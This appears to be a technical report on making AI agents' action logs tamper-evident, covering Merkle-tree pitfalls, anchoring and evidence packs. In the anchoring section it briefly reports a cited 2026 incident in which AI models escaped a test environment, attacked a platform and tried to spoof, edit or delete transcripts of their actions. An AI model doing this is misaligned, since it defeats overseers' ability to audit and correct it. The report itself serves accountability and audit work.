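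A missing prefix would probably do little harm to the purchasing company, since 64 bytes of hash output do not look like a JSON record. Compact binary formats are more exposed. Bitcoin's tree has no prefixes, and a Bitcoin transaction can be exactly 64 bytes long. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) explains that an attacker can construct a valid 64-byte transaction whose second half is the hash of a fake transaction. Once the valid transaction is in a block, the attacker treats it as an inner node and extends the proof down to the fake one. This can fool a light client, a program that checks proofs without downloading whole blocks. The paper estimates that the attack takes 2^81 attempts, plus another 2^40 to set up the funds, and cites two other analyses that estimate 2^72 and 2^60. All are far below the 2^128 attempts that finding a collision should take.

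Bitcoin's main software stopped relaying 64-byte transactions in version 0.16.1, but systems that rely on Bitcoin proofs can still be vulnerable. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* describes how forged proofs of non-existent transactions could remove all voting power from Core Chain, another blockchain.

### The duplicate-leaf fault

Some programs handle an odd number of hashes by pairing the last one with a copy of itself. With three records a, b and c, and with the prefixes left out, they compute:

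```
root(a, b, c)    = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ c) )
root(a, b, c, c) = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ c) )
```

The two lists have the same root. Prefixes do not help, because both calculations have the same shape and the same inputs.

Bitcoin has used this rule from the start. Voight (2012) published the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2012-2459, in *Full Disclosure* once at least 80% of the network was protected against it. The fault affects every list whose length is not a power of two. For instance, the list a, b, c, d, e, f has the same root as a, b, c, d, e, f, e, f. An attacker can only repeat entries in this way, not add new ones.

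That was enough to disable a Bitcoin node, which identifies each block by a hash that depends on the Merkle root. An attacker could take someone else's valid block, repeat some transactions at the end, and send it to the node before the original arrived. The altered block was invalid because it spent the same money twice, but it had the same hash as the valid one. The node stored it, rejected it, and never requested the valid block, because it already had a block with that hash. From then on, the node could not follow the chain.

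Bitcoin's developers kept the tree and changed the software so that a node rejects a block with duplicate transactions before storing it. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* reports no known use of the original attack, but developers accidentally reintroduced a variation of the vulnerability in 2016 and found another in 2023.

In the purchasing case, the fault would make the number of purchases disputable. The program combines the 10,000 record hashes in pairs, leaving 5,000, then 2,500, 1,250 and 625. Because 625 is odd, it copies the last hash, which covers the day's final 16 records. A list with those 16 records repeated at the end therefore has the same root as the real one. If those records belong to eight purchases, someone could present the root as a commitment to 5,008 purchases instead of 5,000.

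A new design can avoid duplicating nodes by using the RFC's split or the promotion rule. Alternatively, it can sign the true number of leaves together with the root and have every verifier check that number. Doing both is better, because the leaf count also prevents anyone from passing off the seventh record as the fourth.

Several agent-record prototypes from 2026 duplicate or have done so:

| Design | Odd number of hashes | What would expose a copy |
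|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | duplicates the last leaf | sequence number and predecessor hash in each record |
| Beshane | duplicates the last hash | signed leaf count, first and last sequence numbers |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili, first version | duplicates the last hash | replaced by the RFC's tree in the second version |

The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues publishes its epoch roots without a leaf count, so verifiers must rely on the records themselves to detect a copied record. A copy must be identical to the original to leave the root unchanged, so it repeats the original's sequence number, and its predecessor hash points to the record before the original instead of to the original. A verifier who has the whole epoch and checks the numbering will notice the copy, but one who only recomputes the root will not.

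Beshane's signed statement for each epoch contains the count, so a verifier can reject the longer list without looking at individual records. The second version of NovaFabric never duplicates the odd hash, and its roots also come with the tree size and a version number for the construction. The prototype in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) promotes the odd hash by default but can be set to duplicate it. Its signed statement of the log's state includes the tree size under either setting.

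Yamakawa's draft prevents duplication by adopting the RFC's tree. It also stores an event count with the root in the anchor record, but the external timestamp covers only the root. A company that follows the draft should sign the count and the root together.

### Signing every record or only the root

One signature on the root covers every record in the tree, so the records don't need separate signatures. This saves more space when the signature scheme produces longer signatures. ML-DSA-65, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has 3,309-byte signatures, about 52 times as long as those of Ed25519.

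| | 10,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 signature on every record | 640 KB | 6.4 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 signature on every record | 33 MB | 331 MB |
| One signature on the root, Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| One signature on the root, ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| Longest inclusion proof for one record | 448 bytes | 544 bytes |

Signing less often also saves processing time. The log server that Crosby and Wallach built in 2009 signed a new commitment after every event and processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core. When they moved the signing elsewhere, the rate rose to 10,500, so signing had taken up about five-sixths of the time.

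Signing only the Merkle root reduces signing work and storage, but it makes the proof for a single disclosed record larger. If each record has its own Ed25519 signature, a supplier who receives one record needs 64 bytes of proof. If only the root is signed, the supplier also needs an inclusion proof, which brings the total to 512 bytes. An auditor who receives all the records needs no inclusion proofs, because recomputing the root checks every record at once.

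If the records have no signatures of their own, the company can't give the supplier a signed record when the agent places the order at 10:42, because the software doesn't sign the root until the evening. Until then, an intruder without the key could replace the records and rebuild the chain. The company also loses the evidence of who signed each record, since the root signature identifies only the program that built the tree. And an unsigned record proves nothing without its inclusion proof, so if the company lost the tree, it would have only plain text.

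Howard and colleagues accept the delay in their framework, which signs the root periodically and counts a transaction as committed only once a signed root follows it. The user gets an answer and a transaction number before then, and has to ask later whether the transaction was committed. The framework runs inside protected hardware, which reduces the risk of tampering in the meantime.

*IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches. In its prototype, servers run by different organisations keep a shared ledger, and each server signs once per batch of transactions. Each client still signs its own request, which includes a hash that identifies the ledger, so nobody can forge the request or move it to a different ledger. The prototype handled more than 47,000 transactions a second.

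The purchasing company can easily store 640 KB of signatures a day, so it should sign each record as well as the root, as Yamakawa requires. With ML-DSA-65, the signatures would take up about 12 GB a year, which is manageable for one agent but could be a burden for a company with thousands of them.

### A chain, a tree per epoch or one growing tree

The company can close a tree at the end of each epoch, such as a day or every 100 records, and start a new one. Or it can keep a single tree and add records to its right-hand side indefinitely. The table compares both with a plain hash chain, using the day's 10,000 records:

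| | Hash chain | One tree per day | One growing tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for record 4,000 | at least 6,000 hashes (192 KB) | 14 hashes (448 bytes) | 14 hashes on the first day, up to 22 (704 bytes) after a year |
| Order of records | each record contains its predecessor's hash | position within the day; days need a separate link | position in the whole log |
| Work to add a record | one hash | one hash now, about one more when the day closes | about two hashes on average, plus a few for each new root |
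| Value that covers the newest record | at once | when the day closes | at once |

The 192 KB for the chain is a best case, in which the chain contains only hashes of records. If the software hashes the full text of each record into the chain, the supplier needs the text of all 6,000 later records.

Adding records to a growing tree takes little computation because a full subtree never changes again. After 10,000 records, the tree consists of full subtrees with 8,192, 1,024, 512, 256 and 16 records. The software needs only their five roots, 160 bytes in all, to add more records. Crosby and Wallach point out that the software can write finished hashes to storage that does not allow overwriting. Zhang uses one growing tree instead of a chain and numbers the records without gaps, so that each record's number matches its place in the tree.

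With a tree per epoch, proofs stay short however old the log is. An epoch of 100 records needs at most seven hashes. But nothing in the trees themselves shows which epoch came first or whether one is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore link the epochs. If M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, they publish

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

A verifier then needs one more hash, R_{t−1}, to get from a record to the published value. If the operator deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch no longer matches the one before it. Beshane does the same by including a hash of the previous epoch's signed statement in each new statement.

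A chain is still useful inside an epoch because, until the epoch closes and has a root, only the chain fixes the order of its records. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues on a log of 10,000 events, the verifier used the chain to detect edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. With the epoch's tree added, the verifier detected changes at all ten. The verifier needs the original tree's hashes for this, since an operator who can rebuild the tree unnoticed can defeat the check. Publishing the chain's last hash would also have protected the final event.

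*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, likewise chains every record and periodically computes a root over a batch. Shamis and colleagues use a small tree for each batch and a growing tree over the whole ledger, and each server's signature covers both roots. For the purchasing company, a chained log with one tree per day is the simplest choice. A growing tree is more attractive if outsiders follow the log continuously, because it lets the operator give them a short proof that today's log extends yesterday's.

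### What a leaf should cover

A root protects only the bytes that go into the leaves. If the company keeps the manager's approval in a separate database and not in the record, someone can change the approval without changing the root. Similarly, a root over the files' contents alone may not reveal that someone has renamed a file. NovaFabric condenses the files from an agent's run into one root, which did not cover the files' names until version 0.106, according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili.

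The designs differ in how much they put into a leaf:

- Zhang hashes the whole event in its canonical form, including the sequence number.
- Yamakawa uses the event's hash, which does not cover its signature.
- Bindschaedler and colleagues use a record of fixed size, with the sequence number, the predecessor's hash and a hash of the content, and store the content separately.
- Howard and colleagues use the transaction number and a hash of the changes that the transaction made to the database.

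Putting a hash of the content into the leaf lets an auditor confirm that a record exists without reading the content. It also means the supplier has to check the content in two steps, first comparing the purchase details with the hash in the record and then checking that the record is in the tree. If the supplier skips the first step, it could accept false details that come with a valid inclusion proof.

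Including the signature in the leaf means that the published root shows the signature existed by the time of publication, so someone who steals the key a year later can't pass off a new signature as the original. The signature also makes the leaf hash hard to guess, since an outsider who tries out possible prices can't compute the matching signatures. This matters because the proof for one record often contains the leaf hash of its neighbour.

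For the purchasing agent, the leaf should therefore cover the complete signed record, including its sequence number, predecessor hash and key identifier. The record should also identify its log, so that nobody can present a record from a test system as a real purchase. The sample record in the previous section would need a new field for this.

Every program must also compute each leaf from the same bytes. Yamakawa's draft stores an event hash as 72 characters of text, beginning with "sha-256:", but its definition of the tree does not specify whether to compute the leaf from this text or from the 32 bytes it represents. The two choices give different roots. Alshammari and Bahsi also hash each message before adding it to the tree, and they define the leaf as H(0x00 ‖ H(m)).

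### Keeping the records behind the root

Nobody can reconstruct records from a root, so the company has to keep the records safe separately. If its disk fails and there is no other copy, nobody can recover what the agent bought from the published root. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying records it holds, and rely on copies kept elsewhere to keep them available.

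If the company loses record 3,999 and has stored no hashes, it can't compute a new proof for record 4,000 or any of the other 9,998 records. Each record's proof contains hashes that together cover all the others, either individually or as part of a subtree. Proofs the company has already handed out remain valid.

Storing the leaf hashes separately prevents this. For 10,000 records they take up 320 KB, and the company can rebuild the whole tree from them. It could then prove that each surviving record belongs to the tree and show that there was once a record at position 3,999. If the supplier had kept a copy of the missing record, anyone could hash that copy and check whether the result matches the stored leaf hash.

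## Putting the root beyond the operator's control

By evening the purchasing company has one root over the day's 10,000 records, but the root protects them only once somebody else holds a copy. The company still has the signing key and every record, so it can change a price, rebuild the chain and the tree, and sign a second root. The new root is as valid as the old one, and nothing in either tree shows which came first.

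AI agents, rather than the company running them, may rewrite the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts of the agents' actions. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records inside an environment that the agents can influence. A second log run by the same company may expose tampering, but the verifier still has to trust the company.

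### Two auditors and two roots

A company that plans ahead can keep two versions of the day from the start. Suppose it wants to claim a purchase of €480 as an expense for tax, and to tell the supplier that it agreed to only €400. It builds a tree for each story:

| | Tax auditor | Supplier's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Price in record 4,000 | €480 | €400 |
| Root | 7c1e… | b950… |
| Inclusion proof | passes | passes |
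| Company's signature on the root | valid | valid |

This is a split view. Neither auditor can detect it alone, because each history is complete and correctly signed. If they compare roots, they will see the difference, and they can prove it if each signed root names the log, the day and the number of records. If the same key signed different roots for the same day, the company either signed two histories or lost control of its key.

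### Consistency proofs

An auditor returning to a growing log wants to know that the operator has only added records since the last visit. A consistency proof establishes this for every record in the earlier tree without revealing any of them. An inclusion proof is not enough because it covers only one record in one tree.

Suppose the auditor saw the log when it had four records, and it has since grown to seven. With the node names from the seven-record tree in the previous section, the two roots are:

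```
old root = N1234 = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)
new root = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ N567)
```

The proof is a single hash, N567. The auditor computes H(0x01 ‖ old root ‖ N567) and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the new tree begins with the same four records in the same order. If the company had altered record 2 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash. No value of N567 would then make the auditor's result match the new root, unless the company had found a hash collision.

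Four is a power of two, so the old root is still a node in the larger tree. The root of the first three records is not, because record 4 has since joined record 3. The proof from three records to seven therefore has four hashes, L3, L4, N12 and N567, and the auditor uses them to compute both roots:

```
old root = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ L3)
new root = H(0x01 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)) ‖ N567)
```

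In the tree that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define, a consistency proof for n records needs at most about log₂ n + 2 hashes. After a year of purchases, that is at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. If a company instead builds one tree per day and chains the daily roots, an auditor who kept last year's value needs all 365 roots since then to recompute today's. Those roots take up less than 12 KB.

Consistency proofs do not rule out a split view, because the company can extend the same four records in two different ways and give each auditor a valid proof for a different branch. The auditors still have to compare the roots they hold, or rely on an outsider that holds one copy for everyone.

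### Four places to lodge a root

| Anchor | What the verifier relies on | Delay | Cost per root | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed root sent to the supplier | the supplier kept it | seconds | almost nothing | the company's records lead to a different root |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | the authority's clock and key | about a second | free or low | the token is missing, late or for another root |
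| Transparency log | the log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | seconds, or up to a day in some certificate logs | free or low | two entries for one day, or a failed consistency proof |
| Public blockchain | the chain stays available and does not reverse | seconds to about a quarter of an hour | $0.002 to $7 | two roots for one day, or none |

The company can send the signed root to the supplier each evening without using a new service. The supplier learns nothing about other purchases from the 32-byte root, and it cannot forge a different one because it lacks the company's key. If the company later produces records that give a different root, the supplier can show the one the company signed.

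The arrangement is weaker for everyone else. A court has only the two parties' word for when the message arrived, and they could agree to backdate it. The supplier may also lose the message, or withhold it when the contents are inconvenient, so the company should ask for a signed acknowledgment. A company with 200 suppliers could also send each one a different root, and nobody would notice unless the suppliers compared them.

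A timestamp from an outside authority can show that the root existed by a certain time. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the company sends the root to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. Anyone with the authority's certificate can check the token later, and EU law gives some of these timestamps special standing. A dishonest authority, or someone who steals its key, could still backdate a root.

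A timestamp stops the company from inventing a version of the day afterwards. But the authority signs whatever hash it receives without comparing it with earlier ones, so the company can have both versions timestamped on the same evening and choose between them when the dispute comes.

A token also shows only the latest time a record could have been written. Brömme distinguishes this anchor time from the time of the event. A root timestamped at 18:00 shows that the record of the 10:42 purchase existed by 18:00, but the company could have written it at 17:55. To also establish an earliest time, the company can copy the token into the first record of the next day. The company could not have predicted the authority's signature, so every record chained after that one must be newer than the token.

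### Transparency logs and witnesses

A transparency log keeps submitted entries in a growing Merkle tree that outsiders can inspect. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, such a log must be verifiable, append-only and globally consistent, meaning that everyone sees the same list. The company would submit each day's signed root as one entry and get back a log receipt, the log's signed proof that it registered the entry.

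Certificate Transparency shows how this works. When a certificate authority submits a website's certificate, a log can immediately return a signed promise to include it, typically within 24 hours. Major browsers require such evidence from more than one log before they accept a certificate. Site owners watch the logs for certificates they never ordered, which is essential because a log records false entries as well as true ones. Cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda says clients can trust that someone will catch wrongdoing as long as someone able to check the entries eventually does so.

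The purchasing company can still register two roots for Monday, but the log makes this split view public by listing both under the company's name. An auditor has to search the whole log for the company's entries to find both, because checking a single log receipt won't reveal the other root.

The log's operator could keep two versions of the tree and hide one of Monday's roots from the auditor. Witnesses guard against this. Each witness stores the last log state it signed, which consists of the log's name, size and root. When the operator submits a larger state, the witness countersigns it only if there is a valid consistency proof between the two states. Witnesses do not evaluate the entries themselves. C2SP, a project that publishes cryptographic specifications, advises clients to check a quorum of these countersignatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

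The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses must cheat for a log to show two auditors different histories. If verifiers require signatures from q of n witnesses, the log needs q signatures on each history. Any two groups of q witnesses share at least 2q − n members, who would have to sign both histories, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, one dishonest witness is enough. A quorum of four raises that to three, but the log then stops if two witnesses go offline. Both auditors must also use the same list of witnesses, or the two groups may not overlap.

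Public witness networks are at an early stage. Google's TrustFabric team, which also runs certificate logs, offers development witnesses for testing and warns that it may reset or withdraw them without notice. Geomys, a company that maintains open-source cryptography software, describes a similar service in *The Navigli Staging Witness*. The service follows shared lists of logs, which update every 15 minutes, and its operators warn of "decent odds of encountering bugs". A company can try out witnessing on such services, but it should not yet rely on them in a commercial dispute.

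The best-known general-purpose log is Rekor, which the open-source project Sigstore runs for software signatures. It accepts signed hashes, so an operator could submit a signed root each day. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025) announced a cheaper version that batches submissions and takes a few seconds to respond. This version no longer returns a signed time, so users get a timestamp from a separate authority. Sigstore promised to build in witnessing "soon" and to make version 2 the default. It now keeps version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", partly because the move to quantum-resistant signatures will force changes on users anyway. Version 2 is in production for anyone who chooses it.

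### SCITT

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from certificates to signed statements of any kind. It came out in June as RFC 9943, a proposed internet standard, and most people know the work as SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Its examples come from software supply chains, but the architecture does not depend on what the statements contain.

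In the purchasing case, the company would sign a statement containing that day's root and submit it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a log receipt. Anyone who knows the service's public key can verify the log receipt offline. The statement names its issuer and its subject, so an auditor with access to the log can find every statement the company registered about its purchasing agent.

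Three features of the architecture affect its value as an anchor:

- The log must be append-only and free of forks, but only inclusion proofs are compulsory. Consistency proofs are optional, so an auditor should ask whether a service provides them.
- A verifier has to trust at least one service that issued a log receipt. The company can register the same statement with several services, and the supplier can later rely on whichever it trusts.
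- A service whose signing key has been stolen may roll its log back to a point before the theft. A root registered after that point could drop out of the log, which is a good reason to have a second anchor elsewhere.

Birkholz and colleagues also warn that issuers may register only some of their statements. They advise verifiers not to accept a statement without a log receipt from a service they trust.

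SCITT's other documents are less advanced than its architecture, but they are progressing. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) defines how a program submits statements over the web. Since registration can take "many seconds or longer", the service may return an address where the program can collect its log receipt later. In late November, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed this document in the final editing queue. A format for log receipts from Microsoft's ledger framework was due for a decision on 17 December.

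The same page listed 39 related documents, mostly individual drafts that the working group has not adopted. About half have AI or agents in their titles, and several define competing formats for recording agent actions. A company can build on the architecture now, but there is no agreed format for what an agent's statement should contain.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single party can quietly rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use one to anchor their Agent Flight Recorder, in the most detailed test of anchoring for agent records so far.

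The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight parts: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and who delegated the task. It encodes the events in CBOR, then chains and condenses them as described in the previous section, with 100 events to an epoch. A contract of about 30 lines stores each epoch's 32-byte value on the blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous one, the epoch number, the sender's address and the time, but no event content.

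To separate the effects of these layers, Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the last. The synthetic workload simulated an agent making 100, 1,000 or 10,000 calls across eight kinds of tools, with about 15% of the calls running at the same time as others. For 10,000 events, over 30 runs, recording one event took:

| Configuration | Layer added | Median (microseconds) | 99th percentile (microseconds) | Bytes per event |
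|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | plain JSON log | 20.3 | 30.7 | 272 |
| Schema | eight-part event in CBOR | 6.0 | 10.0 | 476 |
| Chain | SHA-256 hash chain | 48.2 | 76.8 | 477 |
| Merkle | a tree per 100 events | 48.8 | 4,068 | 512 |
| Full | blockchain anchor | 47.6 | 30,021 | 512 |

The paper gives the full system's overhead as 48 microseconds, but that is the total time to record an event, which is 27 microseconds more than the plain log takes. The slow cases in the last two rows occur at every hundredth event, which closes an epoch. The full system's 30 milliseconds cover preparing and signing the blockchain transaction, but not sending it. A working system could do this work in the background.

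Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five traces of SWE-agent, a coding agent, working on real software problems. Together the traces had only 38 events, and none involved delegation or human approval. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a median of 2.4 microseconds. This supports the general pattern, but 38 events are too few to reveal much about rare delays.

The tampering test, whose results for edits and deletions appeared in the previous section, also covered reordered and forked logs. The detection rates over ten positions were:

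| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed only changes to the final event. Anchoring matters for the last row, the forked log, because a forked log is valid on its own and the verifier needs something outside it for comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored the original branch, recorded a second branch with another recorder, and checked the second branch against the anchored roots. Every forked epoch failed to match.

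That result follows almost directly from the set-up, because any reliable outside copy of the original root, even one in a supplier's inbox, would have exposed the same ten forks. The test also assumes that the operator anchored only one branch and that the verifier knows where to find the anchor.

Another test measured how easily investigators could find planted failures. A text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just the relevant one. This benefit comes from the event format and would be the same without a blockchain.

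### What blockchain anchoring costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchor transactions to Base Sepolia, a test network for a layer-2 chain. Such a chain processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in bundles. Each anchor used about 91,800 units of gas, the measure by which these chains charge for computation. The dollar figures are projections. They assume a price of 30 gwei per unit on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on layer 2, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and an ether at $2,500. One anchor then costs:

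91,800 × 30 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 ≈ $6.89 on Ethereum, and about $0.0023 on layer 2

For 100,000 events, arriving at one per second, this gives:

| Events per epoch | Time between anchors | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Fees vary widely, so the ratio between the columns is more informative than the amounts. The calculation omits the separate fee that layer-2 chains such as Base charge for posting data to Ethereum. Even if that fee doubled or tripled the price, layer-2 anchoring would still be cheap.

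The study's main gap is that it does not compare the blockchain with another kind of anchor, such as timestamps or signed digests sent elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They benchmark the recorder against a plain JSON log, use their own forensic questions, and report detection rates from single runs. The experiments show that the recorder is fast and that an anchor exposes forks, but not that the anchor has to be a blockchain.

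### Whether strangers need a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues nonetheless argue that blockchain anchoring is the only mechanism they compare that disputing parties need not agree on beforehand, whereas a timestamp or a transparency log requires the parties to have already agreed whose infrastructure to trust. In their experiments, only the configuration with blockchain anchoring allowed neutral verification, but none of the other four had any outside anchor.

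The argument has some merit when the company and a foreign supplier have no institution they both trust. Neither can easily influence a large public chain, and it will outlast both of them, whereas a small timestamping firm might take a bribe or close.

A blockchain still depends on some outside agreement. As Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier has to learn which contract and which sender's address belong to the company, perhaps from a signed statement that the company publishes. If two anchors under that address are for the same epoch, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. A company with two contracts and two addresses could avoid this rule by anchoring one history under each, then naming whichever suits it. The supplier therefore needs to have fixed the address before the dispute, or to have a trustworthy place to look it up. The parties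 also have to arrange how to keep and hand over the records and proofs, because the chain stores neither.

The other anchors require less agreement than the argument implies. A timestamp token still works even if the supplier never agreed to the authority that issued it. A court can decide afterwards that the authority was independent and competent, just as it would have to decide whether to rely on a particular chain. With SCITT, the company can register a root with several services and let the supplier choose which to rely on. In an older example, Haber and Stornetta's company printed hashes in the *New York Times*, and nobody who relied on them had to agree on the newspaper in advance.

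Strangers need an anchor that neither side controls and that a third party will find credible later. A public blockchain is one good candidate, but the claim that only blockchains serve strangers is too strong. Brömme, who also prefers blockchains, accepts that timestamps and transparency logs may provide similar properties under different trust assumptions. For the purchasing company, a timestamp and a log receipt for the same root would be a reasonable pair, since the timestamp fixes the date and the log makes a second version visible. Adding a layer-2 anchor would cost less than a dollar a year at one root per day.

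### How long an epoch should last

Until the next root is anchored, the company or an intruder can rewrite every record made since the last anchor. This window lasts as long as the epoch plus the time the anchor takes to become final. If the company anchors one root each evening, an intruder who obtains the signing key at noon can rewrite all of that morning's records, including the purchase at 10:42.

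Shorter epochs narrow the window but cost more. Anchoring every 100 records instead of once a day reduces the exposed records from 10,000 to about 100, but requires 100 anchors a day. At the study's prices, those anchors cost 23 cents a day on layer 2 and $689 on Ethereum. Ethereum also adds a block only every 12 seconds, so a ten-second epoch there gains almost nothing over a slightly longer one.

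The right epoch length depends on how soon somebody might want to change a record. A company that waits to see which purchases the supplier disputes before changing its records must wait weeks, so a daily anchor is enough to stop it. An employee who notices a costly mistake after lunch has a motive to change the record that same afternoon, so the company needs an hourly anchor. Brömme suggests setting the interval by risk, anchoring routine events in periodic batches and high-impact ones, such as human approvals or changes of privilege, immediately. The purchasing company could close an epoch every hour and immediately send the supplier a signed record of any order that needed a manager's approval.

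The software should close the epoch after 100 records or one hour, whichever comes first. With a record limit alone, an agent that slows down over a weekend might take two days to reach 100. The software should also anchor empty epochs, because otherwise an outsider cannot tell an hour with no activity from one whose epoch is missing.

An operator can also deliberately anchor late to extend the time in which records can be changed. The company should publish its anchoring schedule, and somebody outside the company should watch for gaps. Anchors can also be late because the log or chain is down, and the agent may have to keep working in the meantime. The software should record the failure and anchor the waiting roots as soon as the service returns. The supplier can see from the anchor times how long those records were open to change.

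## Assembling the evidence pack

Three weeks after the purchases, the supplier disputes three orders that the agent placed on 16 November. The company has the records, the tree and the anchored root, but they are in separate systems that the supplier can't reach. Someone has to gather the relevant parts into one file that an outsider can check. A mistake in assembling the file can make genuine records fail the check, or leave out the record the supplier needs.

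### From a question to a signed file

The company first writes down the question the pack should answer. Answering "What price did the agent accept for these three orders?" takes a handful of records, while answering "Did a manager approve every order above €450 in November?" takes a month of them. The company should specify a time zone for the period, because an order placed at 23:30 UTC on 16 November falls on 17 November in Brussels. If the pack is meant to hold complete days, the period should begin and end at epoch boundaries. Otherwise the pack will contain only part of a tree, and the verifier can't recompute the root.

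A written query should then select the records, so that somebody else can repeat the selection. The query should also follow the links between records. For example, outcome 4,000 refers to attempt 3,999, and a later cancellation may refer to outcome 4,000. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-CaseVerify*, tested what happens when a link is missing. In their example, an insurance claim depends on a laboratory result. They left the result out before computing the hashes and the root, so every hash matched, and their verifier rejected the bundle only because its rules required one. It also rejected the 12 other faulty bundles they built, all with synthetic data from one kind of workflow.

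The company next exports an inclusion proof for each selected record, unless the pack will hold the whole tree. It can compute these proofs at any time from the stored leaf hashes, but it must have collected some of the other evidence at the time. A timestamp obtained in December can't show that a root existed in November, and a supplier is unlikely to sign an acknowledgment in the middle of a dispute. Alshammari and Bahsi's earlier design for messages between agents therefore assembles a bundle for each message as the system processes it, including any witness signatures the agreed policy requires.

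The company next adds the anchors and public keys, but the fields Yamakawa requires leave out some of what an offline check needs. For a timestamp, Yamakawa's anchor record must contain the token and a hash of the authority's certificate. A verifier can't check a signature with a hash, so the company should ask the authority to include the certificate in the token. For a transparency log, Yamakawa requires the inclusion proof, the tree size, the entry's position and the log's identifier, but not the log's signed root. Without that root, an offline verifier has nothing to compare its computed root with, so the company should add the full log receipt.

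The company then hashes all these files, lists the hashes in the manifest and signs the manifest last. The order matters because two files can't each contain the other's hash. In ProofPack, an open-source personal research project, the manifest lists the hash of the signed file, so the signed file has to leave its field for the manifest's hash empty. That file's signature covers the Merkle root and the hashes of the policy and its decisions, but not the manifest.

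Finally, someone tests the pack on a machine with no network connection. On the company's network, the checking program might fetch a missing key from an internal server without anyone noticing, and the check would then fail when the supplier ran it. The tester should also change one character in a copy of the pack and confirm that the check fails.

### The VAP layout

Yamakawa's format, part of the Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) framework, is a ZIP archive with a manifest and five directories. The draft, now expired, prescribes the directories but not the names of the files in them, so the file names below are invented:

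```
purchases-2026-11-16.zip
    manifest.json
    events/events-0001.jsonl         the day's 10,000 records
    anchors/timestamp.json           timestamp for the day's root
    anchors/log-receipt.json         log receipt for the same root
    merkle/tree.json                 leaf hashes and any inclusion proofs
    keys/gateway-2026-11.json        public key for the records
    signatures/manifest.sig          signature on the pack
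```

An event file may hold at most 10,000 records, so the day's records just fit into one. At roughly 600 bytes a record, that file is about 6 MB before compression.

Yamakawa lists the manifest's fields without explaining the purpose of each. The table gives the error that each one can guard against and how a verifier might test it:

| Field | Error it guards against | How a verifier can test it |
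|---|---|---|
| `pack_id` | confusing two packs about the same day | compare it with other packs |
| `vap_version` | applying the wrong version's rules | compare it with the version in each record |
| `profile` (sector and version) | misreading sector-specific event types | compare it with the profile in each record |
| `conformance_level` | expecting safeguards the operator never promised | only in part |
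| `generated_at` | mistaking an old pack for a current one | not from the pack alone |
| `time_range` | taking a gap outside the period for inactivity | compare it with the times in the records |
| `statistics` (total and counts by type) | losing a file or part of one | count the records |
| `completeness_verification` (Silver and Gold) | overlooking an attempt without an outcome | repeat the count on all the records |
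| `integrity` (file hashes, Merkle root, pack hash) | a changed or replaced file | recompute the hashes |
| `external_anchors` (Silver and Gold) | relying on a root that never left the operator | check each anchor with the outside service's key |

Packs from legal AI services at Silver or Gold level need two more fields. `retention_status` counts the records whose full content survives and lists any legal holds, which are orders not to delete evidence. `enforcement_metrics` counts warnings, blocked exports and suspiciously quick approvals.

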